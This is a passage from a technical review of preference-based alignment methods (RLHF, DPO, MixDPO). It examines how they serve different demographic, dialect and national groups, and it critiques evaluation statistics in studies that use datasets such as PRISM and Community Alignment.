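Oko, Ulichney and colleagues (2026), in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, reply that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch in this example and is not inherent in RLHF. Haghtalab is an author of both papers. The 2026 analysis covers RLHF with reward clipping, which truncates the fitted rewards before policy training. In a representative range of penalty strengths, the distortion of this method grows roughly as $\kappa$ times a bound on the log ratio between the distribution that produced the compared answers and the reference model. If the two distributions are the same, the distortion is proportional to $\kappa$, the best possible apart from a constant factor. In a plain-language summary of their paper, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues conclude that RLHF "does not usually break down simply because users have diverse preferences".

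The reply is persuasive for RLHF, and it gives developers a practical reason to collect comparisons between answers that the starting model writes. It applies less well to DPO, which has no separate reward to clip before the policy trains on it and which developers often run on public datasets of answers from other models. Even when the starting model writes the answers, as in half of Meng and colleagues' experiments, choosing the best and worst of five as the training pair violates the assumption that the two answers are drawn independently. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of ordinary RLHF can be unbounded without independent draws.

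All of these bounds concern the average over the whole population. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, compute distortion for each group separately, against the best single mix of answers for that group. In one study they used 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees in place of answers, and simulated one comparison per person. They trained one policy for everybody with Nash learning and another with a second method, then compared both with an untrained policy that served the four coffees equally often. Both trained policies raised average welfare but lowered it for several of the six overlapping groups, which included groups defined by age, gender and coffee expertise. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.28 under Nash learning, 1.12 under the untrained policy, and 1.08 under a policy that could use group membership.

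Training helped in their other study, in which a language model playing sixteen different personas rated six answers to the question of why the sky is blue. Two of the answers were false. Worst-group distortion was 1.74 for an untrained policy that gave all six answers equally often and 1.36 for Nash learning. When some answers are bad for nearly everyone, training on the average preference helps even the group it serves worst. In the coffee study, where the differences were mostly a matter of taste, training left the worst-served group further behind than no training did.

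## Measuring alignment group by group: PRISM, Community Alignment and a synthetic population

Brodkey and colleagues could identify which groups of coffee drinkers were worse off after training because they knew who had given each rating. Preference datasets often lack this information. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Anthropic's HH, a widely used dataset of about 169,000 comparisons from some 115 annotators. The released data don't link each choice to the person who made it. Two newer datasets, PRISM and Community Alignment, include that link.

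### Two datasets that record who chose

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people, born in 75 countries, for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through the crowdwork platform Prolific in late 2023. The British and American samples, of roughly 300 people each, approximately match census figures for age, gender and ethnicity. Each participant was asked to hold six conversations with language models: two about anything, two about their own values and two about something controversial where they live.

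In PRISM, up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the position as a score from 1 to 100 but did not show the number. The best-rated model then continued the conversation, writing two answers at each later turn. To train with DPO on these data, a developer converts the scores into preference pairs, which discards the size of the gap between scores and so the information about how strongly the participant preferred one answer. Kirk and colleagues caution, however, that scores are hard to compare between people.

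Zhang and colleagues, mostly at Meta, built the Community Alignment dataset with 3,603 annotators in five countries. The annotators picked the best of four answers. In some conversations they responded to prompts the researchers had set, and in others they wrote their own.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603 in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
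| Feedback | Score of 1–100 for each answer | Best of four answers |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| Languages | 99% English | 66% of comparisons in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi |
| People per prompt | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
| Attributes recorded | Age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, countries of birth and residence | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, political orientation, country |

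The number of people who judge each prompt affects how a gap between groups can be interpreted. PRISM participants wrote their own opening messages, so a gap between two groups can come from what they asked about. Older participants, for example, asked more about elections and travel than younger ones. When ten people judge the same four answers, differences in what they asked can't explain the gap. Community Alignment also has many labels from each annotator, which Shirali and colleagues' correction to DPO requires.

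Neither dataset is close to a random sample of the world's population. PRISM's participants are 65% white, and 59% have at least a bachelor's degree. Only 43 of the 1,500 did not finish secondary school. For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues set targets for age, gender, ethnicity and education in each country but missed many. For example, 69% of the Indian annotators are men and 74% are under 35. Annotators over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The instructions were in English everywhere, so even the Hindi data come only from people who know some English.

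Zhang and colleagues also selected a subset of 2,215 annotators balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they could not balance it on education. In the French part, 48% had at least started a graduate degree and 8% had at most finished secondary school. The researchers warn against treating the subset as fully representative.

A dataset can include a group's members and still miss their preferences if nobody offers them an answer they like. Zhang and colleagues looked at how well models express four kinds of values that vary widely in global surveys. "Traditional" values, for example, stress religion, family ties and authority, while "secular-rational" values place less weight on these. When a model wrote four independent answers to an everyday prompt, at least one of them expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking the model for four answers at once "that represent diverse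 values" raised this to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this method for most of the answers in Community Alignment.

They then tested what DPO could learn from PRISM's prompts. GPT-4o played a rater who always prefers the more traditional answer, then judged the trained model against the starting one. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model won 56% of comparisons when trained on PRISM's original answers and 81% when trained on answers written to be diverse. The rater was artificial and GPT-4o was also the judge, but this was true in both conditions, so the difference comes from the answers on offer. The dependence on alternatives that Shirali and colleagues derived for the Borda count therefore also appears in actual training runs.

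### Scores for one group and for all

A common way to score a trained policy on human data is to average its preference margin, the gap in log-probability between the preferred and the rejected answer, over held-out pairs. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs with a margin above zero. Some researchers compute it from the implicit reward instead, which can disagree with the policy about the same pair, as in the jumper example. If group $g$ supplies $n_g$ of the $N$ comparisons and has an average score $s_g$, there are several ways to summarise $G$ groups:

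$$\text{micro} = \sum_g \frac{n_g}{N}\,s_g, \qquad \text{macro} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_g s_g, \qquad \text{worst group} = \min_g s_g$$

The gain over the starting model is the score after training minus the score on the same measure before training. In the invented example below, a developer tests ranking accuracy on 1,000 comparisons from three groups.

| | Comparisons | Before training | After training |
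|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 800 | 60% | 70% |
| Group B | 150 | 58% | 62% |
| Group C | 50 | 56% | 46% |
| Micro average | | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Macro average | | 58.0% | 59.3% |
| Worst group | | 56% | 46% |

The micro average rises by eight points even though group C drops by ten. The macro average also rises, because A's gain offsets C's loss. The worst-group score shows the loss only because the table includes the starting model's scores. A group at 46% after training may have lost ten points or gained ten, so a developer who wants to know how training affected that group needs the change in its score.

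PRISM contains a real case of an average that hides a loss, though it involves choosing among finished models, not training one. Kirk and colleagues repeatedly had panels of 100 American participants pick one model for everybody by average rating. All-white panels tended to pick models that the full American sample rated higher than those picked by representative panels, but non-white participants were worse off with the white panels' choices.

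### Lower margins for small education groups

In *MixDPO*, Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) apply these measures to DPO itself. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on PRISM and on the English part of Community Alignment, and evaluated it on 425 held-out examples from each. On both datasets, under-represented education groups tended to have lower margins than either average. Imai and colleagues conclude that the micro average hides degraded alignment for these groups.

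The results do show masking, but degradation is harder to establish because each group's margin is reported only after training. DPO may have raised the margins of every education group, and the groups with the lowest margins may have started lower. Margins also depend on length, because a text's total log-probability falls with each added token. PRISM participants tended to score longer answers higher, and a group that preferred them more strongly would show lower margins even if the model served it equally well. Subtracting the starting model's margin on the same pair of answers would mostly correct both problems.

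Sample size is also a concern. If the 425 PRISM examples match the educational makeup of the participants, about seven come from people with some secondary schooling, five from people who stopped after primary school and one from someone who did not finish primary school.

### A distribution in place of beta

Imai and colleagues' remedy, MixDPO, starts from the idea that people differ in how sharply they tell two answers apart. Economists have long handled this with "mixed logit" models, in which each choice has its own sensitivity, drawn at random. In DPO, $\beta$ plays the part of that sensitivity. MixDPO replaces the single value with a distribution:

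$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MixDPO}} = -\log\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim p(\beta)}\big[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the log ratio $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Imai and colleagues try two shapes for $p(\beta)$. For the log-normal they estimate the expectation from 16 random draws at each update, and for the gamma distribution they compute it from a formula. The parameters of the distribution are trained along with the policy. Training takes about 2% longer than DPO with the first and 10% longer with the second. Like the methods in a later section, MixDPO needs no group labels.

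Every draw of $\beta$ is positive, so the model assumes that all raters agree about which answer is better and differ only in how reliably they choose it. Imai and colleagues acknowledge this limit. It matters for minorities because the loss treats a rater who firmly wants the opposite of what the majority wants like one who hardly cares. Suppose that the policy favours the majority's answer by a gap of 50, and a rater chose the other one. DPO with $\beta = 0.1$ gives this pair a gradient weight of 0.099. MixDPO with the gamma distribution, at its initial settings, gives it 0.029, because a small $\beta$ is the most likely explanation for such a choice.

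Imai and colleagues nonetheless report that MixDPO protects groups. On PRISM, with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, neither version of MixDPO lowered any group's average margin compared with DPO, and the micro and macro averages both rose. They checked groups defined by age, gender, education, employment and conversation type.

### Whether the margins share a scale

These gains are less informative because the same margin can correspond to different levels of agreement under DPO and MixDPO. With $\beta = 0.1$, DPO fits a 70/30 split exactly at a gap of 8.5, as in the earlier example, and 99% agreement at a gap of 46. Halving $\beta$ doubles both gaps without changing the predicted shares. For MixDPO, the gap has to satisfy $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(\beta\Delta)] = p$, where $p$ is the share of people who prefer the first answer. At the gamma version's initial settings, this gives gaps of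 about 7.8 and 133. The two methods therefore need similar gaps for a 70/30 split, but MixDPO needs almost three times the gap for 99% agreement.

The difference affects training long before any policy reaches these values. Once a pair has a gap of 50 in the right direction, DPO gives it a weight of 0.0007 and has nearly stopped training on it. The gamma version still gives it a weight of 0.0015, so it keeps increasing margins that are already large.

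The reference model's margin is the same under both methods, so a gain in margin over DPO equals a gain in $\Delta$. A method that multiplied every $\Delta$ by the same factor greater than 1 would raise the micro average, the macro average and the average of every group whose pairs the model already ranks mostly correctly, without learning anything new about any group's preferences. Imai and colleagues found a pattern close to this. That doesn't show that scaling explains all of their gains, but their comparison can't rule it out because they ran DPO at only one value of $\beta$.

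The share of pairs with a positive $\Delta$ would be a fairer measure because it stays the same under any stretching. The same would be true of the held-out probability of people's actual choices if each method computed it with its own formula for $p$.

### Win rates that disagree

Imai and colleagues also report win rates, which don't have this problem of scale. GPT-4 Turbo compared each trained model's answers with those of its starting model, which had received only supervised fine-tuning. A score below 50% means that GPT-4 Turbo judged the model worse after preference training. The main text and an appendix each have a table of results for what appear to be the same settings, but the numbers differ. Each cell below gives the main-text figure first, in per cent.

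| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia 2.8B | 51.1 / 58.7 | 59.6 / 61.0 | 62.3 / 64.0 |
| PRISM, Llama 1B | 65.0 / 65.9 | 67.6 / 65.7 | 67.9 / 68.3 |
| Community Alignment, Pythia 2.8B | 35.9 / 38.0 | 41.2 / 43.3 | 47.6 / 47.0 |
| Community Alignment, Llama 1B | 70.7 / 60.6 | 70.8 / 69.0 | 67.5 / 60.6 |
| Anthropic HH, Pythia 2.8B | 69.3 / 69.6 | 71.7 / 65.3 | 58.2 / 58.1 |
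| Anthropic HH, Llama 1B | 71.6 / 75.3 | 73.8 / 76.8 | 54.9 / 61.4 |

The 11.2-point gain in the abstract is the difference between gamma and DPO in the first row. In the appendix, that difference is 5.3 points, mostly because DPO scores 7.6 points higher there. With 425 prompts, chance alone can move a win rate by up to about five points either way, so differences of two or three points mean little.

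In both tables, however, the gamma version beats DPO with Pythia on PRISM and Community Alignment but loses to it by 11 to 17 points on Anthropic HH. Imai and colleagues expected smaller benefits on HH because its annotators and topics vary less, but that doesn't account for a loss this large. On Community Alignment, all three methods leave Pythia worse than its starting model, so MixDPO's "gain" there is only a smaller loss. These win rates average over all prompts, so they can't show which groups benefited.

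Imai and colleagues also propose using the variance of the learned $\beta$ distribution to measure how much preferences vary. During training, this variance generally ended lower on HH than on the other two datasets. But it may partly reflect how easily raters can distinguish the answers. PRISM mixes answers from four different models with pairs that one model wrote twice, and any rater will find the second kind harder to tell apart.

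### Five thousand simulated villagers

Real datasets contain few people from the groups that matter most, so researchers may be tempted to add simulated ones. In *Who Benefits from Alignment?*, Berber and Oğuztüzün built a population of 5,000 "villagers" called the 10th Village. Each has scores on two personality inventories and an age, gender, education, income and occupation, most of which are drawn to match US census figures.

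A language model played each villager. Given the villager's profile and one of ten everyday problems, such as losing a job or having no friends, it wrote a short reflection, a rating from 1 to 5 of how much the problem bothered the villager, an option the villager would choose and one the villager would reject. This produced 50,000 preference pairs. Berber and Oğuztüzün trained Llama 3 8B on all of them with DPO and had the model answer the same ten problems before and after training.

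The answering model received only the problem, not the villager's profile. Another copy of Llama 3 8B scored how closely each answer matched the option the villager had chosen, from 0 to 1. A villager's gain is the score of the trained model's answer minus the score of the starting model's answer.

Berber and Oğuztüzün then regressed the gain on the villagers' attributes and the type of problem. Education had a positive coefficient of 0.0008 per category ($p < 0.001$), and they conclude that more educated villagers benefit disproportionately. The scale has nine categories, from no schooling to a doctorate, so the predicted difference between the lowest and the highest is about 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Under the judge's instructions, scores from 0.7 to 0.9 all count as the same grade of match. The effect probably isn't zero in this simulation, but it is small. With 50,000 observations,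 the standard error is about 0.0002, so even a trivial effect can have a low p-value.

The type of problem mattered far more. The coefficient for social problems, relative to financial ones, was −0.075, almost a hundred times the effect of one step in education and twelve times that of all eight steps. The regression's intercept of 0.028 implies that, for a villager at the baseline of every other variable, training produced a gain of 0.028 on financial problems and a loss of 0.047 on social ones. So training apparently made the model's answers to social problems worse.

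It is unclear how far this extends to other social problems, because there were only five problems of each type. Having 5,000 villagers respond to the same five does not increase the number of problems sampled. One of the five "social" problems was needing social assistance, which many people would call financial.

In a second regression, education made no difference for financial problems, but each step in education added 0.0019 for social ones, or 0.015 from bottom to top. That is only a fifth of the gap between problem types. Berber and Oğuztüzün shuffled the education labels 1,000 times and never got an effect as large. They also found the same pattern when they hid the villagers' profiles from the judge or scrambled them. Both checks suggest that the pattern is in the data, and the check on profiles makes it unlikely that the judge favoured educated ones. The remaining explanation is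 the text that a language model wrote while playing educated people.

In the paper's regression, higher ratings mean more bother and the coefficient for social problems is −0.145, so the villagers found social problems less bothersome than financial ones. This contradicts one of the paper's stronger claims, that social problems already bothered the villagers more and training therefore compounded a disadvantage.

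### Whether a model can stand in for a group

The education effect would still be informative if the simulated graduates and school-leavers chose as real ones do. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) finds language models' answers less diverse than people's in every demographic group and for every type of question. On questions about race, people outside a group tended to describe its members' lives as harder than the members themselves did, and models asked to answer as members described them as harder still.

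*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) tested five models and found that they simulate some groups less well than others. On an opinion survey with known human answers, two of the five matched the answers of the people they were imitating less closely than random answers did.

The same thing happened on a small scale when Kirk and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo to sort participants' own descriptions of their ethnicity. The model put people who had written "american" under white, and the researchers then checked the labels by hand.

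These findings matter for the 10th Village because exaggerated differences between groups could create an education effect that real people would not show. Too little variety within groups would make the standard errors too small and the effect look more certain than it is. Berber and Oğuztüzün say that their synthetic preferences still need checking against human data. A simulated population is more useful when the designer sets the preferences by rule, as Shirali and colleagues did with users who cared only about length, because the right answer is then known and the experiment can show whether a method recovers it.

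### Few people, overlapping groups, many tests

The main difficulty with human data is that changes in small groups' results may be due to chance. In the invented example, group C's drop from 56% to 46% is only 5 fewer correct rankings out of 50. If training made 10 correct rankings wrong and 5 wrong rankings correct, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time.

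The worst-group score needs care because chance alone can make it low. If a model ranks pairs with 60% accuracy for each of ten groups and the developer tests 50 comparisons from each, the lowest of the ten scores will average about 49%, even though the model is equally accurate for every group.

Counting comparisons also overstates how much a developer knows, because one person's choices resemble each other. PRISM has three participants who did not finish primary school. At 19 comparisons each, they would supply 57, but even a modest correlation of 0.1 between one person's choices makes those worth only about 20 independent comparisons. Kirk and colleagues found that samples of 100 people were too noisy to separate PRISM's ten best models clearly. Their finding that one model fell seven places in the ranking among participants from Asia is based on about 60 people.

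Attributes also overlap. A low score for people with little schooling might come from their age, their country, their fluency in English or the subjects they raise. Splitting the data further soon leaves too few people in each group. Six age bands, two genders and eight levels of education make 96 groups, and the 1,396 PRISM participants who held conversations would average fewer than 15 per group. A regression can include several attributes at once, as Kirk and colleagues did when they tested whether different people raise different topics. Of their coefficients, 11% were significant at a level where chance would produce about 1%, so some of the differences between groups are almost certainly real, but that figure alone doesn't show which ones.

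The same arithmetic applies to any long list of subgroups. PRISM's categories for age, gender, education and employment, together with the three types of conversation, come to 27 groups. If a method had no effect at all and the tests were independent, there would be a 75% chance that at least one of the 27 looked significant at the 5% level. The tests are not independent, because each comparison counts once under every attribute. So when MixDPO raises the margin in many groups, much of that pattern comes from the same comparisons sorted by age, then by gender, then by education.

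## Dialects, languages and national opinions before and after alignment: nine open models

Audits of finished models can't show how a group's results changed during preference training. For example, *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) compares DeepSeek-R1's answers with national surveys and finds them about equally close to the answers from several countries, but this could have resulted from any stage of training.

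Some developers release checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at each stage of training. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (Ryan, Held and Yang, 2024) used them to test nine models of 7 billion parameters: two base models (trained only to continue internet text), three models after supervised fine-tuning, and the four chat models below. Comparing the base and fine-tuned models shows the effect of fine-tuning, and comparing the fine-tuned and chat models shows the effect of preference training.

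| Chat model | Base model | Fine-tuning data | Preference method | Preference data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat | Llama 2 | Unpublished | PPO | Unpublished, human ratings |
| Tülu 2 DPO | Llama 2 | Mixed public sources | DPO | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 ratings |
| Zephyr-beta | Mistral | UltraChat | DPO | UltraFeedback, GPT-4 ratings |
| Starling | Mistral | Mixed public sources (as OpenChat 3.5) | PPO | Nectar, GPT-4 ratings |

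Meta never released a version of Llama 2 Chat with only supervised fine-tuning, so the changes measured in that model combine the effects of supervised fine-tuning and preference tuning. All nine models date from 2023, so the study is now mainly a record of how gaps arose in early open chat models.

### Guessing words in three kinds of English

To test dialects, Ryan and colleagues used transcripts of a game in which one player describes a secret word without using certain forbidden words, and a partner guesses it. The players spoke American, Indian or Nigerian English. Ryan and colleagues kept only games the partner had won, cut each transcript just before the right guess and asked the model for the word. A guess counted as correct if it contained the secret word and none of the forbidden ones.

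The base models guessed about 5% (Llama 2) and 8% (Mistral) of the words, with a gap of about one percentage point between dialects. After alignment the gap reached as much as 17.1 points. Most of it appeared during supervised fine-tuning, which raised Mistral's accuracy by the following numbers of points:

| Fine-tuned model | American | Nigerian | Indian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral SFT (later Zephyr) | 29.3 | 20.3 | 15.2 |
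| OpenChat 3.5 (later Starling) | 36.3 | 27.9 | 20.3 |

Preference training changed much less. Training Mistral SFT with DPO to produce Zephyr significantly raised accuracy on American English. Training OpenChat with PPO to produce Starling made no significant difference for any dialect.

Ryan and colleagues conclude that alignment creates the disparity. The small initial gap is weak evidence for that, because a model that loses 92% of games in every dialect has little room to do worse in any of them. Fine-tuning taught the models to play the game, and an existing weakness in Indian English could have become visible only then. The test format also matters a good deal. When Ryan and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen, a Chinese model, its chat version at first did worse than its base version because it explained its guesses and ran out of the ten tokens allowed. With 100 tokens and its own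 chat format, it did best in American English.

Each transcript also records a different game, so harder words or vaguer clues could explain some of the gap. American English doesn't always gain the most. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Yi, another Chinese model, by 7.4 points in Indian English, 4.0 in American and 2.4 in Nigerian.

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, avoids the problem of unequal games by using the same reasoning problems in Standard American English and African American English. All nine base models she tested, from the Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, predicted the African American English version less well. The average difference in loss was 0.56, which makes each token about 43% less probable. The instruction-tuned versions were 3.1 points less accurate on the problems in African American English, while random character errors and translation lowered their accuracy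 by 0.04 to 1.2 points. Yang trained no models, so she can't tell at which stage the accuracy gap arises, and she studied a different dialect from Ryan and colleagues. But her results make it more likely that models handle dialects unequally before alignment.

### Dialect in the replies

A model can understand a dialect without ever writing in it. *Answering in the User's Variety* (Kou, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines whether models reply in the user's dialect, testing ten families of open models, including Tülu 2 and Zephyr, at every stage after pre-training. The researchers wrote 287 requests in Standard American English and in six other varieties, then measured how far the replies moved toward the user's variety. A score of 1 means the replies to the two versions of a request differ as much as the requests do, and 0 means they don't differ at all.

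In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, the score for British spelling was 0.171 in the base model, 0.120 after fine-tuning and 0.058 after DPO. The score for features of African American English was only 0.022 in the base model and near zero after fine-tuning. DPO reduced British spelling slightly more than fine-tuning had, whereas most of the change in Ryan and colleagues' accuracy test came from fine-tuning. After DPO, the model could still write African American English on request, producing its features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with less than 1% by default.

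Nearly everyone therefore gets Standard English, which might suggest that training treats all varieties alike. Kou and colleagues checked this by looking at the training step itself. For each request they compared two replies with the same content, one in the user's variety ($y_v$) and one in Standard English ($y_{\text{std}}$). Let $\hat r(x,y)$ be the log ratio of the reply's probability after a stage to its probability before it, divided by the length of the reply. For DPO this is the implicit reward per token, divided by $\beta$. Their "matching bonus" is

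$$\big[\hat r(x_v,y_v)-\hat r(x_v,y_{\text{std}})\big]-\big[\hat r(x_{\text{SAE}},y_v)-\hat r(x_{\text{SAE}},y_{\text{std}})\big]$$

where $x_v$ is the request in the user's variety and $x_{\text{SAE}}$ the same request in Standard American English. A positive value means that training favours the dialect reply more for a dialect speaker than for somebody who writes Standard English. For DPO on the same OLMo 2 model, the bonus was −0.018 per token for African American English and +0.002 for British English. Over a reply of 100 tokens, −0.018 adds up to −1.8 in log odds, a factor of about six.

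After adjusting for length and for how likely each reply already was, Kou and colleagues found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten families. They chose this test after registering their plan. The analysis they had registered found a difference in the same direction in nine families, but it was clearly above zero in only two. Supervised fine-tuning showed the same contrast, so it isn't specific to DPO. The contrast has little practical effect for now, because models hardly ever write African American English unprompted. Kou and colleagues leave it to speakers of the dialect to decide whether they want models to do so.

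They also reran DPO with changed data on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Fewer than 1% of the prompts in the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter model contain recognisable dialect. Adding up to 20,000 pairs (14% of the total) that preferred replies in African American English or Singlish made no measurable difference on dialect features that were not in the added pairs. Adding 60,000 (33%) raised the score by 0.043 on average, but the model also began to use dialect with people who had written in Standard English. When the pairs also penalised this mistake, the score rose without a detectable increase in unwanted dialect.

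Other work also finds that fine-tuning affects style more than DPO does. *DiaLLM* (2026) measures dialect features in text from models deliberately adapted to dialects. On its logarithmic scale, fine-tuning on a broad set of dialects raised the score by 0.10 to 0.59, and DPO raised it by a further 0.02 to 0.10. In models adapted to particular dialects, DPO lowered the score from its level after fine-tuning. *Aligning to What?* (2025) examines covert bias, meaning the traits and jobs that a model associates with African American English. Post-training, including DPO, left these associations mostly unchanged in Mistral and changed them somewhat more in Llama 3.

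Reward models may not be the cause of worse answers to dialect prompts. Yang gave ten of them the same correct answers to problems in both dialects, and eight gave scores that differed significantly by dialect. The differences were small, and their direction changed with the type of problem. They were also differences between two prompts, while training responds only to differences between answers to the same prompt, so a lower score for the dialect version need not push a policy toward worse answers.

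### Nine languages

Ryan and colleagues tested the models in Arabic, Bengali, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Russian, Swahili and Telugu on two benchmarks. In Belebele, a reading test with 900 questions per language, the model picks one of four lettered answers. In TyDiQA, the model sees one worked example, then copies the answer to a question from a paragraph.

Alignment significantly improved Belebele scores in most languages and never significantly lowered one, although the developers had meant to build English assistants. On TyDiQA, Tülu and Starling improved in most languages, while Zephyr got significantly worse in six of the nine. All four chat models' scores fell in Bengali, by 12.7% for Llama 2 Chat, 9.7% for Zephyr, 8.2% for Tülu and 0.8% for Starling.

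Ryan and colleagues trace this pattern to the fine-tuning data. Tülu's developers had intended to use English data, but 13.1% of their examples were in other languages, 51 languages in all. Most of these came from ShareGPT, a collection of people's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenChat, the model Starling was built on, was also trained on ShareGPT. Zephyr's fine-tuning data, UltraChat, had been filtered more strictly and were 99.9% English. Only 71 of Tülu's roughly 1.3 million examples were in Bengali, and UltraChat had none.

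The explanation fits most of the results, but the Bengali loss is harder to account for. Tülu improved on Belebele in all nine languages, including Bengali, so a shortage of Bengali examples can't have damaged its ability to read Bengali in general. It may have damaged its writing instead, since Belebele answers are single letters and TyDiQA answers must be written in Bengali. Tülu, Zephyr and Starling also differ in more than the languages of their fine-tuning data.

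*Multi-SFT* (2026) supports the general point with a controlled comparison of fine-tuning on a multilingual mix and on a mix with more English. The multilingual mix gave better results on multilingual tests in seven of nine models, while the English-heavy mix kept an advantage on English tests in seven of nine, mostly a modest one. Yi's results are also consistent with this. Its fine-tuning data included an instruction dataset almost entirely in Chinese, and its Belebele score didn't rise significantly in any of the nine languages.

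There is less evidence about DPO's own effect across languages, since Ryan and colleagues attribute the multilingual gains largely to fine-tuning. *Gamayun's Path to Multilingual Mastery* (2025) reports scores before and after DPO for a multilingual model with 1.5 billion parameters. DPO raised the model's score on an English test of following instructions from 40.7 to 56.2, but its scores changed by at most 1.7 points on English multiple-choice tests and at most one point on six Russian tests. The comparison includes no Russian test of following instructions, so it can't show whether the gain was limited to English. None of these projects was designed to vary the languages of the preference pairs, as the Aya experiments in 23 languages were.

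### Survey answers from seven countries

The third test used GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues (2023) compiled from cross-national surveys. It contains 2,556 multiple-choice questions and the share of respondents in each country who chose each answer. One question is whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. Among respondents, 86% of Jordanians and 69% of Nigerians called it unacceptable, compared with 16% of Americans.

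Most questions went to only a few countries, so Ryan and colleagues kept the 245 that people had answered in all of the United States, China, Jordan, Brazil, Nigeria, Germany and Australia. They took the probability that a model gave to each option and compared it with each country's answers. Their measure of agreement is one minus the Jensen-Shannon divergence:

$$\text{agreement}(P,Q) = 1-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M)-\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M), \qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

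The similarity score equals 1 when the model and the country have the same distribution of answers. Ryan and colleagues then measured how much closer the model's answers were to those of the United States than to those of every other country.

| Lead of the United States over | Llama 2 | Llama 2 Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 0.3% | 4.5% |
| China | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Nigeria | −2.5% | 3.5% |

The other models showed similar trends. All of them agreed more with Nigeria than with the United States before alignment and less afterwards, while Germany and Australia kept roughly the same distance from the United States. The developers' nationality didn't reverse this. Yi's answers also moved away from Jordanian, Chinese and Nigerian opinions relative to American ones. Yi had been through only fine-tuning, so preference training isn't necessary for the shift.

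These changes are modest, and some may reflect confidence more than opinion. Suppose that 60% of people in one country and 90% in another choose the same option. If alignment raises the probability a model gives that option from 55% to 95%, the model's nearest country changes from the first to the second, although its most likely answer stays the same. Alignment often concentrates a model's answers in this way.

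In a later audit, *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern. They followed OLMo 2 from the base model through fine-tuning, DPO and a last stage of reinforcement learning, and asked each version to estimate what percentage of people would choose each survey answer. Post-training brought the estimates closer to the World Values Survey, which covers many countries, but further from a survey of American opinion and a global survey about science and health. They suspect that the training data suit some populations better than others. The result counts against the idea that post-training always makes a model more American. It doesn't refute Ryan and colleagues, because the test covers one model and 92 questions, and it measures average agreement rather than whether a model agrees more with one country than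 another.

### A country bias that stayed in the reward model

Ryan and colleagues also examined the reward model used to train Starling. They collected 554 Reddit questions that can be answered with a country's name, such as which country has the best flag, and had the reward model score answers naming each of 181 countries. They reversed the ranking for questions about something bad. The United States ranked second, behind Morocco, and countries in central Africa and the Middle East tended to score low. For about 20 countries, the ranking correlated closely with American public opinion in Gallup polls (0.93 for 2017 and 0.85 for 2023).

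Starling hardly picked up this ranking from its reward model. Ryan and colleagues ranked the countries again by the probability each model assigned to the same answers. Starling's ranking was close to that of its base model, Mistral, and correlated poorly with the reward model's. They attribute this to the prompts used in preference training, which rarely raised such questions and so gave the reward model few chances to influence Starling's answers to them. The measure may also be insensitive, because the probability of a sentence depends partly on how common the country's name is.

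With DPO, a bias can't remain in the reward without reaching the policy, because the implicit reward measures how training has changed the policy. The country rankings of Tülu 2 DPO and Zephyr stayed close to those of their starting models, which suggests that DPO on UltraFeedback taught them little about countries.

### How much is due to DPO

In Ryan and colleagues' audit of nine models, DPO on UltraFeedback changed the dialect results much less than the fine-tuning before it. The audit provides little evidence about DPO as an algorithm, because only two of the four chat models used it, both with the same preference data, and the PPO models differ from them in data as well as method. They acknowledge that they couldn't vary one factor at a time with released checkpoints.

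In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) did the training themselves, so they could vary the data and the algorithm separately. They used Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on 550 questions about contested topics, adapted from PRISM. GPT-4o judged whether each answer supported a position, opposed it or stayed neutral.

Fine-tuning set the models' stances early. On immigration, a dataset of real chatbot conversations made the 3-billion-parameter Llama's answers 38 points more neutral, and nearly all of that shift happened in the first tenth of training. A synthetic dataset made the same model 15 points more supportive. DPO on UltraFeedback then shifted stances on abortion, immigration and climate change by at most 13 points. Bhatia and colleagues describe the effect of preference training as minimal, although SimPO raised support on climate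 change by 27 points.

They suspected the data was responsible, since the preferred and rejected answers in UltraFeedback usually differ in style but seldom in stance. To check, they had another model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they trained the 3-billion-parameter Llama to prefer the supportive answers, its support on immigration shifted by 53 points with DPO and 15 with SimPO, but did not shift with PPO. When they trained it to prefer the opposing answers, DPO moved it only partway toward opposition.

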